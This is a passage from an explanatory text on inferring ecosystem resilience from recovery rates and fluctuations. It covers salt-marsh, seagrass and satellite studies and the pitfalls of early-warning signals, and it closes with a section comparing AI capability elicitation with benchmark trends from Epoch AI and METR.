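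Inferring recovery from natural fluctuations works best where relaxation times are short and sensors are fast. An electricity grid recovers from small disturbances so quickly that it can go through hundreds of relaxation times while its load barely changes, and its operators have good reason not to disturb it deliberately. The 2013 grid study reports that the high-frequency measurements modern grid sensors already supply are promising. For a forest that takes years to regrow, 200 relaxation times would be longer than any satellite record, and the stress would not stay constant for nearly that long.

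## Field studies that measured recovery directly

In the cyanobacteria experiment, researchers raised the light on a population and tested it repeatedly as it neared collapse. Field researchers can't raise the sea level on a salt marsh, and waiting for it to rise takes decades. They have mostly measured recovery at sites along a gradient of stress instead, to check whether the more stressed sites recover more slowly. Those sites usually do, but they also differ from less stressed ones in ways other than their distance from a tipping point.

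### Flooded marshes and dried-out seagrass

Plants lower on a tidal marsh spend longer under water. Marsh plants trap silt and clay, which raises the ground, shortens flooding and helps more plants grow. This feedback could give the shore two alternative stable states, vegetated marsh and bare tidal flat.

Van Belzen, van de Koppel and colleagues (2017), in *Vegetation recovery in tidal marshes reveals critical slowing down under increased inundation*, studied two Dutch marshes, Hellegat and Paulina, using aerial photographs spanning 25 years. They divided the photographs into cells 25 centimetres across and classified each cell as vegetated or bare. If a cell had plants in one photograph and none in the next, they counted it as disturbed and recorded how long the plants took to return. They then grouped the cells by the share of time the sea covers them and estimated a recovery rate for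 each group.

Some cells were still bare in the last photograph, and leaving them out would make recovery look too fast. Suppose 100 cells lose their plants, 50 regain them after four years on average, and the other 50 are still bare after ten years. The recovered cells alone give a rate of 0.25 per year. The standard correction divides the number of recoveries by the total time all the cells spent bare, which gives 50/700, or about 0.07 per year. Van Belzen and colleagues used a correction of this kind.

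Recovery slowed steadily as flooding increased. A linear fit explained 83% of the variation in recovery rate between groups of cells at Hellegat and 59% at Paulina. The marshes gave way to bare flat where the sea covered the ground 47% of the time at Hellegat and 43% at Paulina.

This is not quite the theory's λ, because each cell had lost all its visible vegetation and new plants may have spread in from outside, as in the simulated clearings. The photographs also can't show whether the lower cells were damaged more to begin with.

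The team therefore ran an experiment in the same marshes. They dug up tussocks of cordgrass 25 centimetres across, with their roots and soil, and moved them to six levels on the shore. The levels spanned both the present edge of the marsh and the point beyond which the plants could not survive, because the two need not coincide in a marsh that is still changing. At each level they cut all the growth above ground from five tussocks and left five others uncut. Months later they harvested everything. If f is the biomass of a cut tussock as a fraction of the uncut ones, and Δt is the time since cutting, then

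λ = −ln(1 − f)/Δt

Researchers grew bulrushes at the Blackwater marsh in Maryland in two "marsh organs", frames of plastic pipes cut to nine different heights, with 54 plants in each frame. They cut the plants in one frame in June and compared them with the uncut plants in the other in August.

Recovery slowed with flooding at all three sites. The trend was clear in Maryland, where flooding explained 66% of the variation, but much weaker among the Dutch transplants, where it explained 18% at Hellegat and 28% at Paulina. The formula may add to the scatter because it turns small differences in regrowth between healthy plants into large differences in the recovery rate, λ. Over the 104 days of the Hellegat experiment, regrowth of 95% instead of 90% raises λ by 0.0067 per day, whereas 35% instead of 30% raises it by only 0.0007.

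The paper also appears to give the wrong duration for Paulina, listing 129 days between dates that are 99 days apart. Correcting this would raise every recovery rate at the site by the same factor and leave the trend unchanged.

The experiment lasted one growing season. Cutting left the roots alive, so the experiment tested regrowth and not recolonisation. Both kinds of recovery slowed, which makes it less likely that the team misread the photographs.

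Seagrass on a hot coast is more at risk on higher ground, which spends longer out of the water and dries out. *Evidence for 'critical slowing down' in seagrass* (El-Hacen, Bouma and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment at the Banc d'Arguin, a national park on the coast of Mauritania. The researchers chose a high and a low site in one continuous meadow and set up three blocks of plots at each. In every block, they cleared nine plots of 1 square metre and one of 9 square metres, so that the total cleared area was the same for both sizes, and left another plot undisturbed for comparison. They cleared the plots by covering them with plastic sheets for about two weeks, which killed all the seagrass underneath. For the next two years, they estimated the seagrass cover by eye roughly once a month.

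The seagrass grew back from the edges of the clearings, so they measured recovery as the speed at which each edge moved inwards. These are the averages for winter and spring, when nearly all the regrowth happened, with their standard errors:

| Size of clearing | Low site, mm per day | High site, mm per day | Low site ÷ high site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 square metre | 0.51 ± 0.10 | 0.10 ± 0.02 | 5.1 |
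| 9 square metres | 0.23 ± 0.01 | 0.03 ± 0.10 | 7.7 |

The main result, that recovery was 6.38 times slower at the high site, matches the average of the two ratios. The ratio for large clearings is very uncertain, because the error for those at the high site is three times the rate. The small clearings give a more reliable figure of about five. After two years, the low plots had almost completely recovered, but none of the high plots had. El-Hacen and colleagues add that the larger clearing at the highest level had still not closed after three and a half years.

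They also argue that small plots understate the slowing, which would matter for test design. Large clearings would take longer to close even if their edges moved as fast as those of small ones, but at the low site their edges moved less than half as fast. The evidence that the contrast between high and low ground increases with clearing size is weaker, because it depends on the uncertain ratio.

The experiment's main weakness is that it had only two elevations, too few to show whether recovery falls steadily or drops sharply near a threshold. The three blocks at each site show how much plots vary within the site, but they can't separate the effect of elevation from other differences between the sites. For instance, organic matter made up 6.6% of the sediment at the low site and 2.8% at the high one. Seagrass cover also collapsed twice during the experiment, mostly at the high site, when large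 amounts of sediment settled on the area.

In both the marshes and the seagrass, plants recovered more slowly where conditions were harsher for them, which was on lower ground in the marshes and higher ground in the seagrass. Elevation alone therefore does not determine how fast they recover.

### Comparing recovery with passive indicators

Van Belzen and colleagues tested the passive indicators in a spatial form. As recovery slows, neighbouring patches should become more alike and the differences across a strip of marsh should grow. The team calculated the variance and the correlation between neighbouring cells from images of greenness, at the same levels of flooding as before. This table gives the share of variation that a straight-line trend with flooding explains:

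| Measure | Hellegat | Paulina |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery in aerial photographs | 83% | 59% |
| Recovery of cut transplants | 18% | 28% |
| Spatial variance | 51% | 0% (not significant) |
| Correlation between neighbours | 59% | 20% (not significant) |

They conclude that measuring recovery directly works better than using passive indicators. This is right for the photographs, where recovery showed a clear trend in both marshes but the passive indicators showed one in only one marsh. The transplants look worse than the passive indicators at Hellegat, but the comparison isn't fair because the transplant figures include the scatter between individual tussocks, while the other measures average over many cells.

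The straight-line test also favours recovery over the passive indicators, which barely changed until flooding reached 32% of the time and then rose steeply. A straight line fits that pattern badly even if the late rise is real. Both indicators rose sharply near the tipping point in both marshes, but a rise in variance there need not come from slow recovery. A strip of shore that is half marsh and half bare flat has nearly three times the variance of one that is a tenth bare, because it is more mixed.

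The team also did not test the indicators that researchers use most, variance and autocorrelation over time. They measured recovery from a 25-year sequence of photographs, whereas a spatial indicator uses the pattern within a single image. Part of the advantage of measuring recovery may therefore come from having more information.

A longer experiment in the state of Georgia, reported in *Variance reflects resilience to disturbance along a stress gradient* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2024), gives some support to the direct method. It covered 12 marshes whose soil water ranged from almost fresh to saltier than the sea. Each marsh had four cleared plots and four undisturbed ones, all 3 metres by 3 metres. The researchers killed the plants in the cleared plots with herbicide in 2006 and kept cutting new shoots until March 2010, so that few or no roots would survive. They then recorded the vegetation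 every October for up to 11 years.

Salinity slowed recovery within groups of similar marshes. Undisturbed plots in the saltier marshes did not vary more from one another in vegetation height or cover, so monitoring only undisturbed marsh would not have revealed the difference in recovery. The cleared plots did vary more in saltier marshes while they were recovering, and more variation went with slower recovery. Wang and colleagues suggest using this variation to predict recovery, but doing so requires knowing that a disturbance has happened, which removes the main convenience of a passive indicator.

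The failure in undisturbed plots is weaker evidence than it seems, because four plots give only a rough estimate of variation, even when that estimate is averaged over five years. Plants also covered between 90% and 99.9% of the ground in these plots, which left little room for cover to fluctuate.

Passive indicators did better in a much larger comparison, based on satellite records of vegetation across the world. Lenton, Abrams and colleagues (2024), in *Remotely sensing potential climate change tipping points across scales*, call it the first global confirmation of the theory. The research team looked for sudden losses of vegetation, from causes such as drought and fire, and fitted an exponential curve to the five years after each loss to estimate the recovery rate. They compared this rate with the autocorrelation and variance of the same grid cell, about 25 kilometres across, in the five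 years before the loss.

One microwave record covers vegetation optical depth, which reflects the density of leaves and wood, from 1992 to 2017. An exponential curve fitted 11,538 recoveries at 10,620 locations in this record reasonably well. On average, locations that recovered slowly had higher autocorrelation and variance, and both varied with recovery rate roughly as theory predicts. The match with theory improved when the team kept only the recoveries that an exponential curve fitted best.

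The agreement was better for ranking places than for estimating their recovery rates. In most regions, the rates inferred from autocorrelation and variance erred in opposite directions. The team therefore recommends converting the indicators into recovery rates with curves fitted to the data instead of the theoretical formulas. Individual cells also scattered widely around the average.

Greenness, the second record, tracked recovery much less well, probably because grass can quickly turn a burnt forest green again while the trees are still missing. Vegetation optical depth stays low until the leaves and stems return. Lenton and colleagues credit both records with confirming the theory, which overstates the evidence from greenness. A follow-up, *Reliability of vegetation resilience estimates depends on biomass density* (Smith and Boers, 2023), systematically compared data sets and methods,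 found that the reliability of the estimates depends on how dense the vegetation is, and proposed a procedure to avoid biases in earlier results.

Some of the agreement in the global comparison may come from the method. To calculate a recovery rate from variance, the team needed the strength of the noise, which they estimated using the recovery rate they had already measured. Using the rate inferred from autocorrelation instead gave very similar results, but made the two passive estimates depend on each other. The check that Liu and colleagues examined had the same problem. The team had also subtracted a trend that could bend within about two years, which would remove part of any recovery slower than that and distort the passive indicators, since they came from the same adjusted record.

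The sample also leaves out the most important failures. The team kept only cases where the later vegetation resembled what had been there before, to make sure they were measuring a return and not a shift to another kind of vegetation. Their results therefore provide little evidence about ecosystems that crossed a tipping point.

### When places stand in for years

All of these comparisons rely on space-for-time substitution. Lenton and colleagues define this as the assumption that differences along a gradient in space are equivalent to the changes one system would undergo as the same stress rose over time. If the assumption holds, a frequently flooded part of a marsh shows how a drier part will behave after the sea has risen.

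Slow recovery at the harsh end may simply reflect poor growing conditions, however. Take a population that grows at a maximum rate r until it reaches a ceiling K:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

The population's recovery rate at the ceiling is λ = r. If salt cuts r from 0.10 to 0.05 per day, a small deviation takes 14 days to halve instead of 7. But the population still regrows from any surviving remnant, so the slower recovery does not mean that a collapse is close. In the harvesting model, the maximum growth rate never changes, but λ falls towards zero as the population nears its tipping point. A recovery rate measured in the field is not enough by itself to distinguish these cases.

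A gradient can mislead when the species change along it, as they did in the Georgia marshes. Wang and colleagues found no significant relation between salinity and recovery across all 12 marshes. The seven salt marshes were the most stressed, but they generally recovered fastest, often in as little as 7 months. The three brackish marshes were the slowest, and one had still not recovered after 127 months. A salt-tolerant cordgrass dominated the salt marshes, and other plants dominated the fresh and brackish ones.

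The expected slowing appeared only when the researchers analysed the seven salt marshes and the five less salty ones separately, and even then only in some measures. In the salt marshes, for example, plant height did not recover more slowly where there was more salt. The less salty group included two freshwater marshes and three brackish ones, so differences in species could explain its trend. Wang and colleagues attribute the slowing to stress making the plants less vigorous, which can happen without a tipping point.

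A site's history can also affect its recovery. *Cross‐stressor resilience of soil microbial growth and carbon metabolism under climate change* reports an experiment that put soil microbes through a test drought. In soils already exposed to cycles of drought, the microbes took 6 hours to resume growth in one soil type and 39 hours in another. In soils without that history, they took 19 and 120 hours. Organisms at the harsh end of a gradient may have become hardened in the same way. If so, they may recover faster than organisms at the mild end would after a sudden change to equally harsh conditions. Comparing sites along a gradient could therefore hide slowing as well as exaggerate it.

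In response to these objections, Lenton and colleagues recommend including other factors that vary between places in the statistical model, though they concede that satellites cannot measure some of them, such as soil fertility. They also say that resilience can fall without any tipping point, so researchers need separate evidence that one exists.

El-Hacen and colleagues' statistical model linked recovery directly to elevation and to the film of microscopic algae and bacteria on the sediment. The film had the strongest negative effect of the environmental variables they measured. They suggest that it could keep the sediment bare by sealing it and making it inhospitable to seagrass. They also point to earlier mass die-offs, which mainly struck the high parts of the meadow. But with only two sites, the model cannot fully separate the effect of elevation from that of other differences between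 them. The film also did not stop any of the clearings from gradually recovering. The researchers conclude that the cleared plots were apparently too small to stay bare permanently.

The case for two stable states is stronger in the Dutch marshes. Van Belzen and colleagues found mostly dense vegetation or mostly bare ground at intermediate levels of flooding, with little in between, as expected if both states are stable. Earlier experiments in the same marshes had found that plants must reach a certain density to establish themselves, which the simple growth model above does not allow for. The vegetation pattern alone is weaker evidence, because a marsh that is still spreading also has bare ground that plants have not yet reached.

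Their experiments also removed some of the differences between places. The Dutch team moved comparable tussocks, with their own soil, to every level, so the plants at the bottom of the shore had not always grown there. The marsh organs removed more of these differences by exposing plants to different depths of flooding at a single location. These designs make it much more likely that flooding caused the slower recovery, but they do not show whether it slowed growth in general or weakened the feedback that keeps the marsh in place.

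Van Belzen, van de Koppel and colleagues offer a more modest interpretation in *Disturbing signs*, a poster about the salt-marsh work. They say that recovery should slow as the vegetation nears extinction, whether it declines gradually or collapses abruptly. On this view, slow recovery is a sign that the plants are near the limit of what they can survive, but other evidence is needed to show what will happen at that limit.

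Following the same places over time would avoid the substitution, but good records are rare. In the global satellite comparison, most locations had only one large disturbance, so the team could not measure whether recovery had slowed there and used the passive indicators instead. Among cells with a significant trend in at least one indicator, the share losing resilience rose from 28% in 1992–2004 to 59% in 2004–2017. Interpreting the indicators this way assumes that a relation found between places also holds within each place as it changes.

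Most of that increase corresponds to a fall, from 34% to 7%, in the share of cells where autocorrelation and variance moved in opposite directions. Lenton and colleagues warn that merging data from different satellites can produce this pattern. The team looked for sudden jumps when satellites joined or left the record and found none, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't exclude it.

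Simms, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Stability landscapes*, use frequent satellite measurements to follow how UK grasslands respond to major droughts. They estimate how fast an ecosystem changes and use this to reconstruct the valleys of its stability landscape. Their conference abstract includes no recovery rates or comparison with passive indicators, so it is too early to say how well the method works.

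The simplest test would be to repeat the marsh experiment at the same levels every few years. Blackwater is a better place for this than the Dutch marshes, which collect enough sediment to keep up with the rising sea relatively easily. Blackwater receives little sediment, is sinking below the water, and has lost about half its marsh since the 1930s. If recovery there slowed further as flooding increased, researchers would no longer have to use one part of the shore to predict the future of another.

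## What a falling recovery rate does not show

Marsh plants recovered more slowly where the sea covered them for longer, but researchers could not tell from slow recovery alone whether the marsh would collapse or merely thin out. The same doubt applies to slowing in any system. The recovery rate λ must fall to zero at a fold, but researchers can't conclude from a falling λ that a fold is near, or from a steady one that the system is safe.

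### Slowing with no collapse ahead

To see whether slowing is specific to collapses, Kéfi, Dakos and colleagues (2013), in *Early warning signals also precede non-catastrophic transitions*, took the harvesting model and changed its ceiling on biomass, K. At K = 10 the population collapses at a fold, as in the earlier calculations. At K = 2 there is no tipping point, and biomass declines smoothly as the harvest rises. Recovery slows anyway, as solving the model at K = 2 shows:

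| Harvest rate c | Biomass | λ per day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.54 | 1.50 | 0.65 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 1.88 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

An observer who measured λ at harvest rates of 0 and 1 and assumed a fold would extend a line through the two values of λ² and predict a collapse at a harvest rate of 1.33. At that rate, the population still has a biomass of 0.73, and recovery has already begun to speed up.

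When K is close to 5.2, λ falls almost to zero and the decline is steep. Raising the harvest rate from 1.5 to 1.6 cuts biomass from 2.5 to 1.0, but biomass recovers along the same path when the rate is lowered again. Variance and autocorrelation rose in all three cases, though less steeply at K = 2. Kéfi and colleagues found the same rise before transcritical and Hopf bifurcations.

The reason is that λ measures how sensitive the stable state is. If the harvest rate changes permanently by a small amount Δc, growth and harvest balance again at a biomass that differs from the old one by

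(f_c/λ) × Δc

where f_c is the effect of a unit change in c on the population's rate of change. A small λ therefore means that small changes in conditions move the population a long way, whether or not a collapse lies ahead. Kéfi and colleagues think that slowing is still worth tracking for this reason, even in systems where nobody expects a catastrophic shift.

This problem affects shocks and passive indicators equally, and measuring more precisely doesn't help, because λ really has fallen. A better test for alternative stable states is to start populations at high and low biomass under the same conditions. At K = 10 and a harvest rate of 2.3, a population that starts at 5 grams per square metre grows to 6.6, while one that starts at 1 shrinks to 0.5. At K = 2, both end up at the same biomass. A hysteresis experiment can also test for alternative stable states. Knowing the feedback helps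 too, since in this model they are possible only if K is more than about 5.2 times H, the biomass at which the harvest reaches half its maximum.

The average state and the way disturbances die away can also hint at which type of bifurcation is approaching. Kéfi and colleagues note that the average state usually changes little before a fold, whereas at least one population visibly declines to zero before a transcritical point, and disturbances die away in oscillations before a Hopf bifurcation.

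### Collapse by chance

A run of bad years can push a population out of its basin while the basin stays the same. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes give the typical waiting time for such an escape as proportional to

exp(ΔV/σ²)

where ΔV is the depth of the valley and σ² is the strength of the noise. Suppose that ΔV/σ² is 10. If the noise variance doubles, the ratio drops to 5, and escapes become about 150 times as frequent. The valley has not changed, so λ has not changed either, and a shock test would detect nothing.

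Variance would rise, as in the earlier false alarm from stronger noise. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes recommend checking variance against recovery rates from pulse experiments, but a manager who found λ unchanged would be wrong to relax, because the population is in more danger than before. A separate record of weather variability would help the manager explain the rise in variance without dismissing it.

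Neither method gives warning of a single overwhelming event, such as a megafire or a heatwave that bleaches a reef. Whether the system recovers from such an event depends on the size of its basin of attraction.

### Light that varies too much

Fluctuating conditions can also remove a stable state, as happened in Kaul's simulation of cyanobacteria when the light varied too strongly around its average of 600. Kaul calls this a noise-induced transition and notes that researchers had already produced such transitions in electrical circuits, lasers and chemical reactions.

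An experimenter who ran shock tests under a steady lamp would miss this danger. Under the variable lamp, however, recovery should slow down. The simulated light changes much faster than the biomass can, so the population in effect responds to the average production over all the light levels. Recalculating the stable state from that average (an original calculation, not one of Kaul's) gives these recovery rates:

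| Standard deviation of the light | λ per day |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 |
| 200 | 0.14 |
| 300 | 0.05 |

The stable state disappears at a fold when the standard deviation of the light is just under 320, close to the level at which all of Kaul's simulated populations died. The stress here is the variability of the light, and recovery tests would reveal it if the experimenter kept varying the light while the population recovered. Passive indicators are already measured under the real, variable conditions. This holds only if the light varies quickly compared with growth.

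Kaul also tried to demonstrate the effect in eight half-litre chemostats of *Aphanizomenon flos-aquae*. The average light was 83 in four vessels and 300 in the other four. In each group, two vessels had constant light and two had light that changed every minute, with a standard deviation of half the average. Kaul tracked the cultures by their cloudiness and the fluorescence of two pigments.

At an average light level of 83, the cultures persisted under constant light but declined under variable light. The difference was significant on all three measures (p = 0.002, 0.037 and 0.011). At an average of 300, every culture declined under both constant and variable light, and an equipment failure led to the loss of some replicates.

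Kaul believes this is the first experimental demonstration of a noise-induced extinction in a biological system. The evidence is thin. Each significant result compares two vessels with two others. In a separate run, a culture under constant light of 87 showed signs of bleaching, which Kaul interpreted as leading to extinction, so even the control conditions may have been close to harmful. The variable lamp was brighter than 87 nearly half the time.

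The results also fit the chemostat model poorly. With the published parameters, varying the light around 83 would reduce a thin culture's growth only from 0.45 to about 0.41 per day, still twice the experiment's dilution rate. Kaul's own fit gives a maximum growth rate of 0.023 per day. Dilution would wash out any culture growing that slowly, but the figure may be an hourly rate mislabeled as daily. The experiment makes it plausible that variable light killed these cultures, but it doesn't show that a stable state vanished. Kaul applied no shocks, so the experiment also can't show whether recovery slowed first.

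### Stress that rises too fast

A population can collapse on the way to conditions that it could survive indefinitely. Van der Bolt and van Nes showed this in the chemostat model by raising the light steadily from 100 to 800, well short of the tipping point at 1,047. The critical rate was about 50 units a day, which completes the rise in two weeks. When the light rose more slowly than that, biomass grew from 6.2 grams per cubic metre to its new stable level of 21.8, but when it rose faster, the population died out.

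At a light level of 800, a population needs at least 11.6 grams per cubic metre to shade itself enough to stay in the basin of attraction for survival. That is nearly twice what it has at the start. Even at the model's highest possible net growth, 0.09 per day, it needs seven days to grow that much. Raising the light to 800 by more than 100 units a day is therefore certain to kill it, and the actual limit is lower because growth is rarely at its maximum.

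Shock tests at fixed light levels would have given no sign of danger, because the recovery rate is 0.08 per day at a light level of 100 and higher at every level above that, up to 800. Recovery would be too slow to measure while the light is rising, since a deviation takes between three and a half and eight days to halve. Passive indicators such as variance and autocorrelation do no better. According to Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, they may stay roughly constant before rate-induced tipping, or even fall slightly.

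Staying below the critical rate is less safe when there is noise. When van der Bolt and van Nes raised the light by 48 units a day and added random fluctuations, some populations collapsed. This happened more often when the fluctuations were slow enough to raise the light for a while. *Tipping points and cascading transitions* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in a simple model of global temperature with a critical rate of about 0.175. At a rate of 0.16, the model followed its moving stable state without noise, but weak noise made it much more fragile.

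A reference vessel would help show whether the speed of a change matters. If a culture grown at a light level of 100 collapses when the experimenter switches the lamp straight to 800, but another survives a slow rise to the same level, then speed matters, and the experimenter can look for the fastest rise a culture can survive. Such rate-induced tipping has so far been shown only in models. Van der Bolt and van Nes say that nobody has yet observed it in a real ecosystem, and suggest chemostats as a good place to look for it.

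### Systems that recover too slowly to test

Slow systems give late warnings even when they do approach a fold. Van der Bolt (2020), in *Times are changing*, explains that a slow system's state lags behind the stable state as conditions change, and that further slowing is hard to see in a system that was already slow.

Suppose a forest starts with a relaxation time of 20 years, and stress rises steadily until the forest reaches a fold in year 100. Under the square-root law, the relaxation time doubles to 40 years by year 75. Measuring one recovery well takes about one relaxation time, so a test begun in year 75 would end around year 115, after the tipping point. A test begun in year 50 would finish in time, but the relaxation time would then be only 28 years, a change that is easy to miss. A plankton population with an initial relaxation time of 20 days would leave time for well over a hundred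 tests in the last 25 years.

Passive indicators are affected more, because they need records many relaxation times long. They can still work if the stress changes slowly enough. Van der Bolt and co-workers analysed sediment cores from the eastern Mediterranean, where the deep water has repeatedly lost its oxygen as changes in the Earth's orbit strengthened the African monsoon. Each reading covered about 10 to 50 years. In the two deeper cores, variance and autocorrelation rose before most of the events.

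A slow system that has passed its tipping point declines gradually, which hides the danger but leaves time to act. In the chemostat model, a population moved from a light level of 1,000 to 1,100 still has 18.5 grams per cubic metre after a month. That is more than it needs to avoid collapse at 1,000, so it recovers if the experimenter turns the lamp back down. Researchers can see where a slow system is heading by looking at sites that have had decades to settle under the higher stress, provided the sites are otherwise similar.

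### A shock in the wrong direction

In a system with several variables, an experimenter can disturb and measure the wrong one. Let x and y be the deviations of juvenile and adult fish from their normal numbers, and suppose that

dx/dt = −ax + 0.02y

dy/dt = 0.02x − y

Rising stress lowers a, and the tipping point comes when a is almost zero. The experimenter removes some of one age group and times the recovery of the same group:

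| Group removed and counted | Half-life at a = 0.5 | Half-life at a = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Juveniles | 1.4 days | 14 days |
| Adults | 0.7 days | 0.7 days |

The juveniles' recovery slows tenfold, but the adults' recovery doesn't visibly change. Removing juveniles and counting adults reveals the slowdown little better. The slow recovery does affect the number of adults, but their deviation never exceeds 2% of the shock, so ordinary noise would hide it.

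Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013), in *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning*, found this problem in a model of a predator that eats only adult prey. The predator collapses at a fold when its death rate reaches 0.553. Near the fold, the slow direction lies almost entirely along the number of juvenile prey. Random variation in juvenile deaths produced a warning, but only in the juveniles. When the noise affected adult prey, or affected juvenile prey, adult prey and predators equally, as bad weather might, no group showed a warning, and autocorrelation fell. The predator's numbers gave no warning in any of the tests.

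Boerlijst and colleagues note that people who monitor fish stocks often count only the older fish. The researchers also found silent collapses at the model's other fold and in a more detailed model with individual body sizes. They concluded that ecologists should reject the idea of universal warning signals. Nobody knows how common such cases are in nature.

The direct method has an advantage here because an experimenter can disturb each group in turn and measure all of them, whereas a passive observer depends on the weather to disturb them. An experimenter who shocks only one variable once loses this advantage. Knowing which feedback could drive the collapse narrows the search, in this case to the juveniles.

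Recovery can even speed up as danger grows. In the equation dx/dt = k(x − a)(x − b), the recovery rate is k(b − a), where b − a is the distance to the edge of the basin. If stress halves that distance and quadruples k, the system recovers twice as fast but can withstand a shock only half as large. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes cite a theoretical study of populations that grow poorly when sparse, where a slow change compresses the basin in a similar way, and variance and autocorrelation fall before the collapse. Measuring recovery and tracking these statistics would then both give false reassurance, so an observer needs some idea of how the basin changes before deciding which trend signals danger.

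### Ranking is easier than dating

Ranking two populations by fragility requires only that the more fragile one recovers more slowly. Predicting when a population will collapse also requires knowing the kind of tipping point, measuring λ precisely and forecasting the stress.

If the harvest rate in the earlier example with K = 10 is now 2.3 and rises by 0.03 a year, the population reaches its tipping point in ten years. A manager who has measured λ correctly at harvest rates of 2.0 and 2.3, and knows that a fold lies ahead, can forecast this almost exactly by extrapolating λ² to zero. If the second measurement is wrong by 10%, the forecast can be anywhere from 7 to 15 years. Extrapolating λ instead of λ² from the correct measurements gives 24 years. If the fishery then expands half as fast as planned, the true time to the tipping point becomes 20 years, and an unlucky season could still bring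 the collapse forward. In all these cases the second measurement is still lower than the first (0.33 against 0.47 per day when measured correctly), which correctly shows that the population has become more fragile.

Ranking systems by recovery rate still requires the systems to be comparable. The population with K = 2 recovers at 0.50 per day at a harvest rate of 1, and the one with K = 10 recovers at 0.47 per day at a harvest rate of 2. They look about equally fragile, but only the second can collapse. Kéfi and colleagues describe the indicators as relative measures that can be interpreted only against a baseline and do not show how far a system is from the transition.

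Recent reviews still caution against using warning signals to predict when a system will tip. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes argue that the signals indicate the approach of instability but not its timing, size or nature, and should be treated as evidence of changing resilience rather than predictions of collapse. They also call the signals necessary but not sufficient for an approaching transition, which is too strong as a general rule because their own review describes collapses without any slowing. Fang and colleagues likewise associate slowing with a gradual approach to a bifurcation, and warn that mixtures of gradual change, noise and speed are harder to diagnose.

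With a reference system, recovery rates can give a rough distance to the tipping point rather than just a ranking. If an experimenter slowly drives one culture to collapse and records λ along the way, the recovery rate of a second culture of the same strain can be compared with that record. The estimate is good only while the second culture is under the same variability as the first and responds to light in the same way. Cells that adapt to strong light, as the cyanobacteria did, would need a new reference.

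## Eliciting AI capabilities compared with watching benchmark trends

An experimenter can dilute a culture of cyanobacteria and time its recovery, or leave the culture alone and study its fluctuations. People who want to know what AI models can do have a similar choice. They can follow benchmark trends, which are the scores of successive models on fixed tests. Or they can do what evaluators call elicitation, which means working hard to bring out everything one model can do, through better prompts, tools, repeated attempts or fine-tuning (further training on selected examples).

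### How Epoch AI and METR calculate their trends

A single benchmark stops being useful once the best models score close to 100%, so a long record has to join several of them. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale of general capability. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and in its simplest form reads

score = 1/(1 + e^(−k(C − D)))

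C is the model's value on the index, D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and k is the steepness of the curve. A model with C equal to D scores 50%. The curve converts the index value, which has no meaning by itself, into an expected score on each benchmark.

A steep benchmark can make steady progress look like a sudden jump. Consider two benchmarks with invented steepness values, k = 0.4 and k = 0.1. If capability rises by 14 points a year, scores climb from 10% to 90% in about nine months on the first and in more than three years on the second. Someone who watched only the first would report a leap, even though capability rose at a constant rate. A steep change is therefore poor evidence of a tipping point, as it was for the populations that declined steeply without a fold.

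Epoch AI finds that the best models have gained 14 points a year on its index since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem in writing before they answer. Models without this training gained 6 points a year. If o1-mini's score of 136.6 in September 2024 is extended at 14 points a year, it reaches about 167 in November 2026. On Globaia, a third-party dashboard of Epoch's scores, the best model of that month, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scores 174, which is half a year ahead of the trend line. The comparison is rough because Epoch refits the whole index when it adds models and benchmarks, which can shift earlier scores by a few points. The starting point also matters, since a line from o1, released three months after o1-mini, would reach 169.

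METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses a unit that is easier to picture. It introduced the 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). This is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a logistic curve to its successes. If t is the human time, the curve is

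p(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance that the model succeeds, h is the 50% horizon and β describes how quickly success falls on longer tasks. The 80% horizon comes from the same curve and equals h divided by 4^(1/β). Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists these values from METR's data file, as it stood in October 2026:

| Model | 50% horizon, hours | 95% interval, hours | 80% horizon, minutes | 95% interval, minutes |
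|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 | 2.7–10.4 | 49 | 21–105 |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 | 3.3–13.6 | 66 | 32–132 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 | 5.3–60.6 | 70 | 27–170 |

The 50% horizon doubled from GPT-5.2 to Claude Opus 4.6, while the 80% horizon rose by only 6%. The intervals are so wide that comparing just these two models is weak evidence of whether the horizons are diverging. METR reports that the two measures follow very similar trends over the whole series.

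The long-run trend in METR's time horizons is more robust than the individual estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor does not affect the doubling time. However, the doubling time would be biased if METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people, because the measured times for long tasks would then be too short. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test this.

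A tenfold increase in time horizon also does not always represent the same amount of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) fitted a flexible curve to data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, tasks that took humans longer were hardly more difficult for the models. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

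By May 2026 METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. That November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and finds that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. Models did worse where the work needed judgment. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. However, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were rated "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

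### What else can raise a published score

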